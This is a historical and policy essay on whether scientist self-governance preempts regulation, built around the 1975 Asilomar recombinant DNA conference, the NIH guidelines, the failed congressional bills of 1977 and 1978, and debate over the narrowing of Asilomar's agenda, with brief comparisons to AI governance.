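# Scientist self-governance as a way to preempt regulation, from recombinant DNA to AI

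## What it means for self-governance to preempt regulation

Scientist self-governance means that the people who work in a field write and apply its rules. The best-known example is a February 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California, where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for a new way of combining genes. Scientists and policymakers have invoked the meeting ever since, for gene editing and lately for artificial intelligence, but they don't agree on what it was an example of. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports three competing accounts distinguished by the historian Luis Campos: a model of ethical responsibility, a needless disruption of good research, and a self-serving attempt to subvert oversight. People who hold the last view often say that the biologists "preempted" regulation, meaning that they governed themselves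 first to prevent, delay or weaken a law. "Forestalling" is a safer word because "preemption" has a separate meaning in American law.

### The letter and the meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has assembled from more than one source, often different species. Enzymes cut the strands, the loose ends join, and a carrier such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria) takes the combined DNA into a host cell, which copies it. The usual host in the early 1970s was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that a laboratory strain might pass a dangerous new gene to strains that live in people. In July 1974 eleven of them published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer two types of experiment: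 building plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking the DNA of cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They also urged caution in joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to devise guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

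The meeting ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had led the letter's signers, settled the invitation list. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, he and four fellow organizers recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk on a four-level scale. Containment ranged from ordinary good practice, such as not eating in the laboratory, at the "minimal" level to airlocks, showers on the way out and treated exhaust air at the "high" level. They also recommended using bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and postponing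 some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), an account by the man who became director of the NIH that summer, reports that four or five people voted against the provisional statement. The day after the meeting, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the agency issued its own guidelines in mid-1976.

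### Who writes the rule, and who can punish a breach

Rules for a technology differ in who writes them and who can punish people for breaking them. Four kinds of rule illustrate the range.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment: a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make or keep | The developer | No authority; colleagues, customers and reporters can damage the developer's reputation |
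| Soft law: standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations | Standards bodies, professional societies, sometimes government agencies | No court directly; a funder or a buyer can make compliance a condition of its money |
| Self-regulatory organization (SRO): a private body that governs its own industry | The body, in some cases subject to a government supervisor's review | The body, by discipline or expulsion, with the supervisor (if there is one) behind it |
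| Statute | A legislature | Courts and agencies |

Self-governance covers the top of this table and part of the middle. It includes all voluntary commitments and any soft law that insiders write and apply themselves. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) fully belongs only if it answers to nobody outside the industry, and the best-known SROs do answer to outsiders. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* describes a class of SROs that make binding law for their industries under the oversight of federal agencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Industry participants in FINRA and its predecessors wrote rules, inspected firms and expelled members, while a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviewed the rules and kept authority over the consequential decisions. Google proposed a body on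 the same pattern for AI in June 2026, as Thomas recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

The biologists moved along the scale within two years. Their 1974 pause was a voluntary commitment, which scientists observed universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The Asilomar statement was soft law. The NIH guidelines are harder to classify. Peterson notes that the agency had no statutory authority to regulate, and that its director went along with the scientists' wish for "guidelines, not regulations". But the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money, so the guidelines were binding in practice for laboratories that depended on its grants, though companies using their own money could ignore them.

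### Three outcomes under one word

"Preempting regulation" can name three different outcomes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In the plainest case of preemption, the legislature passes no law. Most people who accuse the Asilomar biologists of preempting regulation mean this, since Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and enacted none. A milder form is when a law passes years late or without its strictest parts.

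Codification is a different outcome, in which a legislature passes a law that makes the insiders' practice a legal duty. This happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that a study commission recommended adopting the NIH guidelines as a city ordinance, and the council agreed. Peterson adds that the ordinance went further than the guidelines by requiring extra containment and health monitoring. The National Library of Medicine's overview states that none of the decade's federal, state or local proposals became law, which cannot be right if Cambridge had an ordinance. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the local rules around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry there to operate.

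The remaining outcome is federal preemption, the legal doctrine by which US federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, as Sykes and Vanatko explain in *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for Congress. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) sorts it into four categories. In the first, Congress states in the law what it displaces. In the other three, courts infer displacement because Congress meant to occupy the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law conflicts with the federal one in some other way. Federal preemption doesn't require self-governance, and an industry's code cannot displace a state law by itself, however widely the industry follows it.

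The outcomes can follow one another, though. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) favors self-regulation for AI and argues that codifying it later can support federal preemption where state rules become conflicting or excessive. An industry might then write a code that Congress enacts, and the resulting law might override stricter state rules. This would look like a gain for regulation if one counted only federal statutes, but residents of the stricter states could reasonably see it as a loss.

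### Motive, effect and harm

The accusation that self-governance "exists to keep government out" combines three claims. The claim about motive is that the insiders wanted to avoid a law. The claim about effect is that self-governance prevented a law that would otherwise have passed. The claim about harm is that the public ended up less protected than it would have been otherwise. Each can be true without the others, as some hypothetical cases show.

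Self-governance can preempt a law even when its creators did not intend it to. Suppose a dozen laboratories that breed soil fungi adopt a code requiring air filters after a technician falls ill. No legislator has heard of them and no law is in prospect, so they cannot be trying to avoid one. Six years later, a fungus escapes from a laboratory abroad, and a senator's staff begin work on a bill. They find the code and advise the senator to drop the bill, which the senator does. Whether anyone is worse off depends on what the bill would have added. If it would have covered laboratories that never signed the code, the loss could be serious.

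Suppose a legislature will vote on Thursday on requiring outside inspections for the makers of home gene-testing kits. On Monday the makers publish a code under which they inspect themselves, and on Thursday the bill fails. The timing is strong evidence that the makers meant to stop the bill, but much weaker evidence that the code stopped it. If the bill lost by two votes and three members cited the code, the code probably caused the defeat, but if it lost by forty, it would have failed anyway. Even if the code did defeat the bill, it may not have done harm, because the bill might have required an obsolete test where the code required a good one.

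Finally, suppose that a legislature copies an industry's code into statute four years after the industry wrote it. The code's writers may have hoped to avoid a law, or they may have wanted one all along to bind competitors who cut corners. In the plainest sense they did not preempt regulation, because a law now exists. But the legislators started from the insiders' draft and may have passed a weaker law than they would have written from scratch. Whether the law looks like progress or capitulation depends on what it is compared with. The public is better off than it would be with no statute, because a court can now punish a breach, but it may be worse off than it would be under a law the legislators had drafted themselves.

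The evidence on motive at Asilomar is mixed. Peterson reports that some participants feared governments would come under pressure to ban the research unless scientists showed they took the hazards seriously. Fredrickson writes that lawyers at an evening session warned of lawsuits and workplace regulators, and that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) interprets the meeting as a public performance of responsibility, in which scientists declared their restraint before outsiders could impose any.

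Other evidence doesn't fit this picture well. Berg and his cosigners cited only hazards as their reason in 1974, and they asked a government agency to write guidelines, which would be odd if they wanted to keep government away. The Asilomar organizers offered their rules as a guide until national bodies had established codes of practice. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg objected to one panel's draft rules because he feared that self-governance would lead to a law, with the rules "crystallizing into legislation". Avoiding a ban was probably one of several motives, and stronger for some participants than for others, but motives don't show what effect self-governance had or whether it did harm.

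### The accusation and the defense

Stated as an argument, the accusation runs as follows.

1. The people who develop a technology stand to gain from permissive rules.
2. When they write the first rules, they define the problem as the risks they know best and leave other questions out.
3. Their visible restraint weakens political support for a binding law.
4. Rules without an outside enforcer protect the public less well than the law they forestall.
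5. Therefore self-governance leaves the public worse protected, and developers have an interest in that result.

*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* against using Asilomar as the model for gene editing, supplies the first two premises. It also charges that, for many US biomedical scientists, successful self-regulation was "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention". Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* supplies the third premise, warning that voluntary rules can create the appearance of accountability without the substance. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) extends the criticism to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary principles that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in 2017.

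The fourth premise is the most important, because without it the argument shows only that a law failed to pass. It is also the hardest to establish, because it compares actual rules with a law that was never passed. Some critics' objections don't depend on whether it is true. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but bred distrust in the long run, which would be a harm even if no dangerous organism ever left a laboratory.

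The defense has a similar shape.

1. Insiders know things about the technology that regulators do not know and cannot easily learn.
2. The technology changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes.
3. Insiders can adopt rules quickly and revise them as evidence comes in.
4. Insiders have reasons of their own to follow the rules.
5. Therefore expert-led rules protect the public sooner and better than the statutes realistically on offer, and a law that they make unnecessary is no loss.

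An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, applies the first two premises to AI. It argues that training data and safety evaluations are proprietary or exist as insiders' tacit knowledge, and that rules calibrated for one model would need substantial revision for the next. The gap between the speed of technology and that of law is called the pacing problem. For the third premise, defenders can cite the Asilomar statement, which called for protection to be strictest at the start and anticipated that its risk ratings would be revised up or down.

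The fourth premise needs the most scrutiny. Gavoor argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for AI companies, so they need not be unusually virtuous to take part. For recombinant DNA, the National Library of Medicine credits scientists' sense of professional obligation, but also the NIH's power to withhold money, which was an outside sanction held by a government agency. An industry that pays for its own research does not face that sanction.

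Supporters and critics of self-governance agree about the effect of Asilomar more than their tone suggests. *Pathogen Security* says approvingly that "by being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation," and *CRISPR Democracy* makes nearly the same claim as a criticism. They disagree about whether this did harm, largely because they compare self-governance with different alternatives. Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend private standards for AI as a "second-best" approach, preferable because practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. A critic who compares the same standards with the law that a well-informed public would have written will find them inadequate. Both camps also assume that a federal law on recombinant DNA was coming and that the biologists' rules stopped it, which could be false.

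## Did the biologists' rules stop a federal law?

Congress came close to regulating recombinant DNA research in 1977 and tried again in 1978, but passed no law either time. The NIH guidelines probably helped to prevent one, mostly by keeping the research under some control while the alarm faded. Disputes inside Congress and new evidence about the risk did at least as much. The usual explanation, that legislators saw no need for a law because scientists had already made rules, is at best half right. Most of the bills came after the guidelines, the NIH's own staff drafted the first of those bills, and the main House sponsors wanted to write the scientists' safety standards into law. Without Asilomar, Congress might not have considered any bills at all.

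### What the participants feared

The most direct evidence of motive comes from Roger Dworkin, a law professor and one of the four lawyers at the meeting. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), he recalled three days of technical talks in which questions about public policy went unanswered or were out of order. The exception was a remark he heard repeatedly, that it was crucial to avoid outside control.

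Dworkin gave the warning about lawsuits and workplace-safety law on the third night. It would have been elementary to lawyers, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening", and many took him for an opponent of the research. He had meant to advise them that if they wanted to avoid outside control, they should err on the side of regulating themselves too much. The organizers spent most of that night working on their statement, and in the morning several of them told him that the legal session had had a major effect on it. Dworkin concluded that only two policy concerns had tempered the result, "the twin terrors of personal liability and external control".

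He may have overrated his own talk. He had written to Berg to ask for the slot, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. But Fredrickson and Peterson also describe the talk as influential. A bigger difficulty is that fear of lawsuits and fear of legislation are different motives. A biologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adopt strict rules even if Congress never acts, because a defendant who followed the profession's standard is in a better position than one who followed no standard. Some of the strictness that looks like an attempt to forestall legislation was probably meant to protect against lawsuits.

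Fear of government also led some participants to oppose the rules. Xconomy reports that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Joshua Lederberg both warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory. Both voted against the statement, and Lederberg complained that the organizers had "railroaded" the group. Both wanted to keep the government out, so their opposition suggests that voluntary rules were not an obvious way to do it. They thought rules would attract government intervention, and for the next three years they seemed to be right.

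Later recollections mostly agree with Dworkin's. Grace reports that both attendees and critics often name avoiding outside regulation as a large motive. She also passes on a more specific suggestion from the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). One working group disagreed with the recommendations, and the organizers would not publish its view at length. Krimsky thought this was because visible disagreement might have prompted others to take control. But he was inferring a motive from an editorial decision, and the organizers could have had more ordinary reasons, such as wanting a short document.

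Dworkin did not think the biologists were cynical. They had paused their own work, invited opponents and reporters, and risked their colleagues' anger, and he doubted that any of them had benefited. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, likewise credit the people involved with "a genuine concern for public health".

### A federal agency's guidelines

By the time Congress took up the subject, the biologists' rules had become NIH guidelines. The NIH's advisory committee spent much of 1975 drafting them from the Asilomar statement, and many scientists thought the first full draft weakened that statement. Berg criticized the draft, and 48 biologists at a workshop signed a joint protest. According to Peterson, a new subcommittee weighted toward more cautious scientists then wrote another draft, and the full committee tightened the rules in December after several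 days of argument. Biologists who wanted only the weakest rules that would keep legislators away would have had little reason to complain about a lax draft. Fredrickson issued the final version on June 23, 1976.

Fredrickson could not issue the rules as a regulation, so their force came from the NIH's power to withhold grants, a penalty no professional society could match. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, completed in 2000, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, recounts how Fredrickson used this power against one researcher.

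In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried without authorization to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with recombinant DNA. A committee of NIH employees found that he had violated both the guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and, for three years, limited his ability to win new ones.

The NIH was less effective at detecting violations. In 1977 biologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned the insulin gene with a plasmid that the agency had not yet certified as safe. They later destroyed the clones and started again with a different plasmid. The NIH learned of the violation from a reporter at *Science*. William Gartland ran the agency's recombinant DNA office with a staff of one.

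A company that funded its own research had no grant to lose. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology firms, paid UCSF scientists under a contract to make bacteria produce the hormone somatostatin. Because no NIH grant was involved, nobody sent the agency the usual paperwork.

Accounts differ on whether companies had to follow the guidelines. Grace writes that nobody ever required them to, but that they apparently always did. She credits social pressure, strong incentives and larger safety budgets, and suggests that companies complied more rigorously than most academic institutions. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, however, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to comply.

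Peterson describes an arrangement between the two. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told the FDA to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. A drug company could therefore ignore the guidelines without breaking any law, but it might then be unable to sell its product. A company whose product did not need the FDA's approval, such as a bacterium for cleaning up oil, faced no such pressure. By 1980, Walters writes, firms like Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting plans for large-scale production to the NIH's committee.

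Baskin and colleagues describe the guidelines as four decades of successful self-regulation. That description fits the technical content, which scientists largely wrote. But the NIH, a federal agency, issued the guidelines, revised them and had the power to penalize violations, so they were only partly self-governance. If the guidelines did forestall a law, NIH funding was part of the reason, and that funding would have existed without Asilomar.

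### What the bills would have done

The National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve federal bills between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest one. It would have replaced local rules with federal ones for a limited time, which mattered to the NIH because Cambridge and other towns were making their own. More ambitious bills soon overtook it.

By March 1977 many people in Washington thought a law was inevitable and were arguing about what it would contain. On April 6, Fredrickson described federal policy to a Senate health subcommittee (*Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology*, 1977). A House subcommittee under Ray Thornton of Arkansas held twelve days of hearings between March and September, transcribed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

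Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed the most drastic change, a bill (S. 1217) that would have given a new national commission authority over the research, including privately funded work. The bill also worried people who dealt with patents. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* pointed out that the bill made no special provision for information that researchers disclosed to the government, so the ordinary freedom-of-information law would apply. A university or company might have had to describe an invention to the government, and so to its competitors, before it had a patent.

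Representative Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, wrote a less radical bill, H.R. 7897. It would have extended safety requirements beyond the NIH's grantees and given the federal government broad power to inspect laboratories. Under its federal preemption clause, a state or town could keep its own rule only if that rule was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment.

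In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for Rogers's subcommittee in early 1978, Zimmerman wrote that these differences were mostly about administration, and that everyone had agreed throughout that the actual safety standards would be the NIH guidelines. He was promoting a new bill and had reason to play down the conflict. But if he was even roughly right, the law that critics accuse the biologists of forestalling would have codified rules that the biologists had largely written.

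Codifying them took more than a sentence extending them to everyone. The section of the guidelines on roles and responsibilities assumed that the researcher had an NIH grant, so it made no sense for a private company, and the guidelines gave nobody the power to inspect or fine one. Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, planned to sponsor a bill that would fill these gaps for two years. It would have done the following:

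- made the sections on containment and on types of experiment binding on all laboratories, public and private;
- let the secretary inspect laboratories, or delegate most of the inspecting to local safety committees;
- let the secretary suspend the department's grants, impose a civil fine of $5,000 or ask a court to stop the work;
- let the secretary exempt an experiment quickly if it posed no significant risk, but require public comment before any major change to the standards;
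- set up a commission to study the long-term uses of genetic manipulation, with no power to regulate.

The fine was mainly for companies, which had no grants to suspend.

The government could also have acted without Congress. In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, proposed using section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the secretary make and enforce regulations against communicable disease. Officials reviewed the idea at length in the winter of 1977–78 and concluded that it would work legally, but many feared it would set a precedent for regulating other activities. So private laboratories escaped binding federal rules partly because the executive branch decided not to use a power it already had.

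State legislators took up the issue too. The New York legislature passed a bill on recombinant DNA in 1977, about a year after the NIH guidelines appeared. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it, but the state enacted a law on the subject in 1978. New York's legislators evidently did not think the guidelines were enough.

### Lobbying for and against a law

In 1973, participants in the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids helped start the controversy by voting to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Four years later, 137 delegates to the same conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece against regulation in *Reason*, attributes the change in position to evidence. It reports that by April 1977, Berg, Stanley Cohen and Roy Curtiss had concluded that their original concerns were vastly overstated.

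The magazine was not neutral, but Curtiss's change of mind deserves some weight because he had been one of the most cautious biologists in the field. Fredrickson recounts that Curtiss answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memo calling for tighter restrictions, and that he pledged to stop some of his own experiments.

Other scientists, including Fredrickson and Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, wanted a law, as long as it was mild. Fredrickson grew more anxious for one after November 8, 1977, when Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned him closely in the Senate about the UCSF insulin experiment. Stevenson then took the biologists through what they had done, step by step, and told them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. Fredrickson decided that he needed a mild law that overrode local rules within six months,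 or he would have to give up on self-regulation. He later endorsed the Staggers–Rogers bill as "the most promising solution yet proposed".

According to Zimmerman, university administrations also lobbied considerably for one part of that bill, strong federal preemption, while environmental and public-interest groups lobbied against preemption. Harvard had an interest in it because Cambridge had adopted its own ordinance after a citizens' board reviewed the research. The House committee passed the bill in March 1978. The Harvard Crimson's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* reports that an aide to an opposing congressman called Harvard's lobbying as effective as any interest group's and "reasonably oblivious to the public interest". A Harvard representative answered that there was honest disagreement about what the public interest was.

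Biologists and their universities therefore lobbied both for and against federal regulation. Many biologists fought Kennedy's commission, while their universities wanted a federal law because only a federal law could free them from stricter local ones. The universities' campaign for a statute was also self-interested, and it failed.

### Why no bill passed

Several explanations are in circulation. They overlap, but they don't predict quite the same events.

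| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The guidelines satisfied Congress | Few bills after June 1976 | Most of the bills came after that date |
| Lobbying killed the bills | Bills fail where lobbyists object and pass where they approve | Kennedy's commission failed, but so did a bill with the preemption clause that universities had sought |
| The alarm receded | Bills become milder as evidence of safety accumulates, and interest does not return | The 1978 bill was simpler and temporary, and the run of bills ended in 1979 |
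| Congress got in its own way | Bills stall even when members agree on the safety standards | Procedural amendments held up the 1977 bills |
| Asilomar caused the bills by publicizing the danger | Bills follow publicity, without any accident | They did |

The guidelines probably did not satisfy Congress. By late 1977 Fredrickson, who ran them, didn't think they were enough, and it would be odd if legislators had been easier to please. It is more plausible that a divided Congress could let the bills lapse because some rules were already in force. According to the National Library of Medicine, some members wanted strong legislation and penalties, others trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Deadlock would have been harder to defend if the research had been completely uncontrolled.

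In a related explanation, Walters writes that an implicit "social compact" eventually emerged, under which an expanded NIH committee continued as the main overseer from 1979. The committee had changed since it first met after Asilomar. In 1978 Califano asked for lay members, and Fredrickson agreed with reservations. The new committee had 25 members, a third of them non-scientists, and Thornton, who had left Congress by then, became its chair. So if Congress was satisfied in 1979, it was with an arrangement that scientists had accepted under political pressure.

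The historian Susan Wright gives lobbying a leading role. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that biomedical organizations used early and selective reports of the new safety evidence to stop the bills. Peterson attributes the outcome to both disagreement in Congress and lobbying by scientists who wanted the NIH to stay in charge. The timing suggests that lobbying may have mattered, because Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in September 1977, about three months after the Gordon Conference letter. But he cited new evidence, as the lobbyists had, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying would have achieved if the evidence had pointed the other way.

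The evidence about the risks did change. In 1975 biologists worried that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. According to Fredrickson, a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, led scientists to dismiss this as a serious hazard. Participants in further workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the NIH eased its containment requirements for *E. coli* in January 1979. Walters notes that several industrialized countries relaxed their policies at roughly the same time. This is some reason to think that the evidence, and not just lobbying in Washington, influenced the American change.

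According to Grace, Berg believes interest also faded because people stopped wanting to ban the research once they saw its commercial prospects. This explanation fits later events better than earlier ones. Peterson notes that press coverage had shifted from disasters to medicines and crops by 1980. Kennedy, however, had given up on his bill three years earlier.

A less dramatic explanation is that Congress's own procedures and rivalries stalled the bills, and people who tell the story as one about scientists tend to underrate it. Zimmerman, who watched from inside, blamed a "deluge" of amendments about minute procedural details, which slowed the 1977 bills in committee until they perhaps stopped through "sheer inertia". Friction between Rogers and Staggers also helped to hold up H.R. 7897. Zimmerman does not mention this friction, but he was writing on the letterhead of a subcommittee that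 answered to both men. Even after the two chairmen joined forces and won the committee vote in March 1978, opponents of preemption were angry about how Staggers had run the vote. The bill never got past the committees.

Several causes together can explain why the bills failed. The 1977 bills were so complicated that they stalled, and by the time their sponsors had a simpler one, the danger looked smaller and a law seemed less urgent. Lobbying probably sped this up. The guidelines made inaction tolerable to members of Congress, because the research would still have some rules without a law.

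### What difference Asilomar made

The last explanation in the table addresses a different question, why there were bills at all. Fredrickson thought the scientists had brought the trouble on themselves. He wrote in 1991 that by restricting their own work, they had "jeopardized the freedom" on which it depended. In the preface to his memoir, he adds that many critics became less tolerant once the public learned what dangers the scientists had been discussing. Fredrickson was closely involved in the controversy, which by his own estimate took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978, but the order of events supports his view. No laboratory had an accident with recombinant DNA in these years, so legislators were reacting to a danger they knew about mainly because biologists had announced it.

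Whether Asilomar forestalled a law depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the biologists had never published their 1974 letter or held the meeting, the research would have spread quietly, few legislators would have heard of it, and a federal bill in 1977 seems unlikely unless someone had fallen ill. Compared with this, Asilomar made a law more likely. But if they had published the letter and met without agreeing on anything, Congress would have had the same frightening headlines and no rules in force. A law would then have been much more likely than it was, so in this sense the rules did help to forestall one. People who say that Asilomar prevented legislation usually seem to have the second comparison in mind, but the first is just as relevant to a scientist deciding whether to raise an alarm.

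Rules written by scientists cannot have been enough on their own to prevent statutory regulation, because Britain adopted it after the same meeting. British biologists took part, including Sydney Brenner, one of the organizers. Fredrickson notes that by 1991 an expert committee was advising the Health and Safety Executive and the environment ministry, which had legal authority over the work. The comparison is only a partial check, because the countries differed in other ways. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, so the British public had a recent reason to worry. Britain was also willing to use its workplace-safety law, whereas American officials did not use section 361.

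The public seems to have lost little when the 1978 bill died. The hazards feared at the 1975 meeting never appeared, and the bill would have provided two years of inspections and modest fines to hold companies to standards they apparently followed anyway. Kennedy's commission would have been a larger change, since it would have taken decisions about the research away from the agency that paid for most of it. Fredrickson argued that nobody should judge the 1975 meeting by the fact that the hazards never appeared. This is fair to the participants, who could not have known, but whether the public lost anything when the bills died does depend on what happened later.

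## Who decided, and what was left off the agenda

If safety is the only measure, the public lost little when Congress failed to regulate recombinant DNA. Many of Asilomar's critics reject that measure. They argue that a small group of biologists reduced a broad public question to one about laboratory safety, and so kept for themselves decisions that should have belonged to everyone. The critics are largely right about how the organizers narrowed the agenda, but it is less clear that a broader meeting would have produced better rules. When residents of Cambridge got power over the research in 1976, they adopted much the same rules as the biologists.

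### How the organizers chose the question

People had been arguing about the larger questions for well over a decade. In the late 1950s the geneticist Hermann Muller predicted that society would clone people of exceptional ability, and by the early 1970s theologians, philosophers and lawyers were debating whether anyone should alter human genes at all. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces this debate in the United States and West Germany and argues that Asilomar narrowed it. In 1971 James Watson told a congressional panel that scientists and doctors should not decide about human cloning by themselves, and he called the belief that such advances were inevitable "laissez-faire nonsense". Four years later he opposed the rules that biologists had written for themselves.

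Berg faced the same questions in 1971, when he presented his planned experiments at a summer school in Sicily. About eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such work. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but hardly got to speak, according to an earlier history quoted in Cobb (2025), *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

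Berg had more control at Asilomar. Cobb writes that the guest list seems to have been largely Berg's personal choice, though nobody has studied it closely. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how one candidate was left off it. Donald Brown, who oversaw one of the working groups, asked the MIT biologist Ethan Signer about the risks of combining bacterial DNA with that of higher organisms. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and the organizers did not invite him.

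Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, an organization of left-wing scientists. The group sent the meeting a document that Sydney Brenner recalled "most people just read and threw away". But the organizers may not have been solely responsible for the group's absence. One member, Jonathan King, said that having a single left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

When the meeting opened, the virologist David Baltimore, speaking for the organizers, ruled out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. He said that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". Berg had already given a similar answer to Kenneth Quade, a Wisconsin citizen who wrote that month to ask whether laboratories would soon be producing human life. Brandt found Berg's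 handwritten reply: "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference".

Nobody had put commerce on the agenda, so Baltimore had no need to rule it out. In November 1974 Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the July letter asking colleagues to hold back. Berg knew about the application before the meeting. His student John Morrow, who had done some of the work and was disputing Stanford's choice of inventors, had written to him on January 23. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that Berg was horrified, and argues that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick.

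Cobb is probably right about how it would have looked, but that is weaker evidence of what the organizers wanted, since Berg had expressed reservations about patenting academic research when Stanford's licensing manager approached him the year before. Still, the participants who did not know about the patent voted on rules for a technique without knowing who might profit from it.

The choice of question also settled who was qualified to answer it. A microbiologist knows better than almost anyone how long a weakened strain of *E. coli* survives in the gut, but has no special knowledge of whether parents should choose their children's genes, or who should own a technique that taxpayers paid for. Setting the agenda is therefore a form of control, because it decides matters without anyone having to win an argument about them. A participant who thought that nobody should ever alter human genes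 could not put that view to a vote at Asilomar, because Baltimore had ruled the subject out.

Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, thought even the narrow question was too broad for the people in the room to decide. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he warned them that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a social decision. This seems right, since biologists' training qualifies them to estimate the chance that an organism will escape, but not to decide how large a chance other people should have to accept.

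### What the critics think it cost

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made the fullest version of the criticism in a 2015 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, when scientists were planning a summit on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They argue that once scientists narrow a debate to the risks scientists know best, everyone else has to defer to them. Experts then tend to dismiss wider objections as ignorance. But studies of technical controversies have repeatedly found that opponents understand the technology well enough and disagree about how to live with it.

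The essay's main example is genetically modified crops. The biologists at Asilomar did not consider the deliberate release of organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. When American regulators later approved releases with little public notice, activists had to sue to get the environmental reviews the law already required. The essay interprets the boycotts, wrecked research plots and trade disputes that followed as citizens reopening everything Asilomar had excluded.

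This account attributes a lot to one meeting, Asilomar, though regulators had years to ask the questions the biologists had skipped. West Germany's controversy over genetic engineering in the 1980s was more intense than the American one. Brandt traces its themes to German criticism in the 1960s, much of which compared the new biology with Nazi eugenics. People evidently could distrust genetic engineering for reasons that had little to do with Asilomar.

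Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that leaving out the larger questions did not stop people from raising them. In March 1977 protesters took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum, chanting "We shall not be cloned". That month Signer, whom the organizers had left out, appeared with Berg on national television and said the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place".

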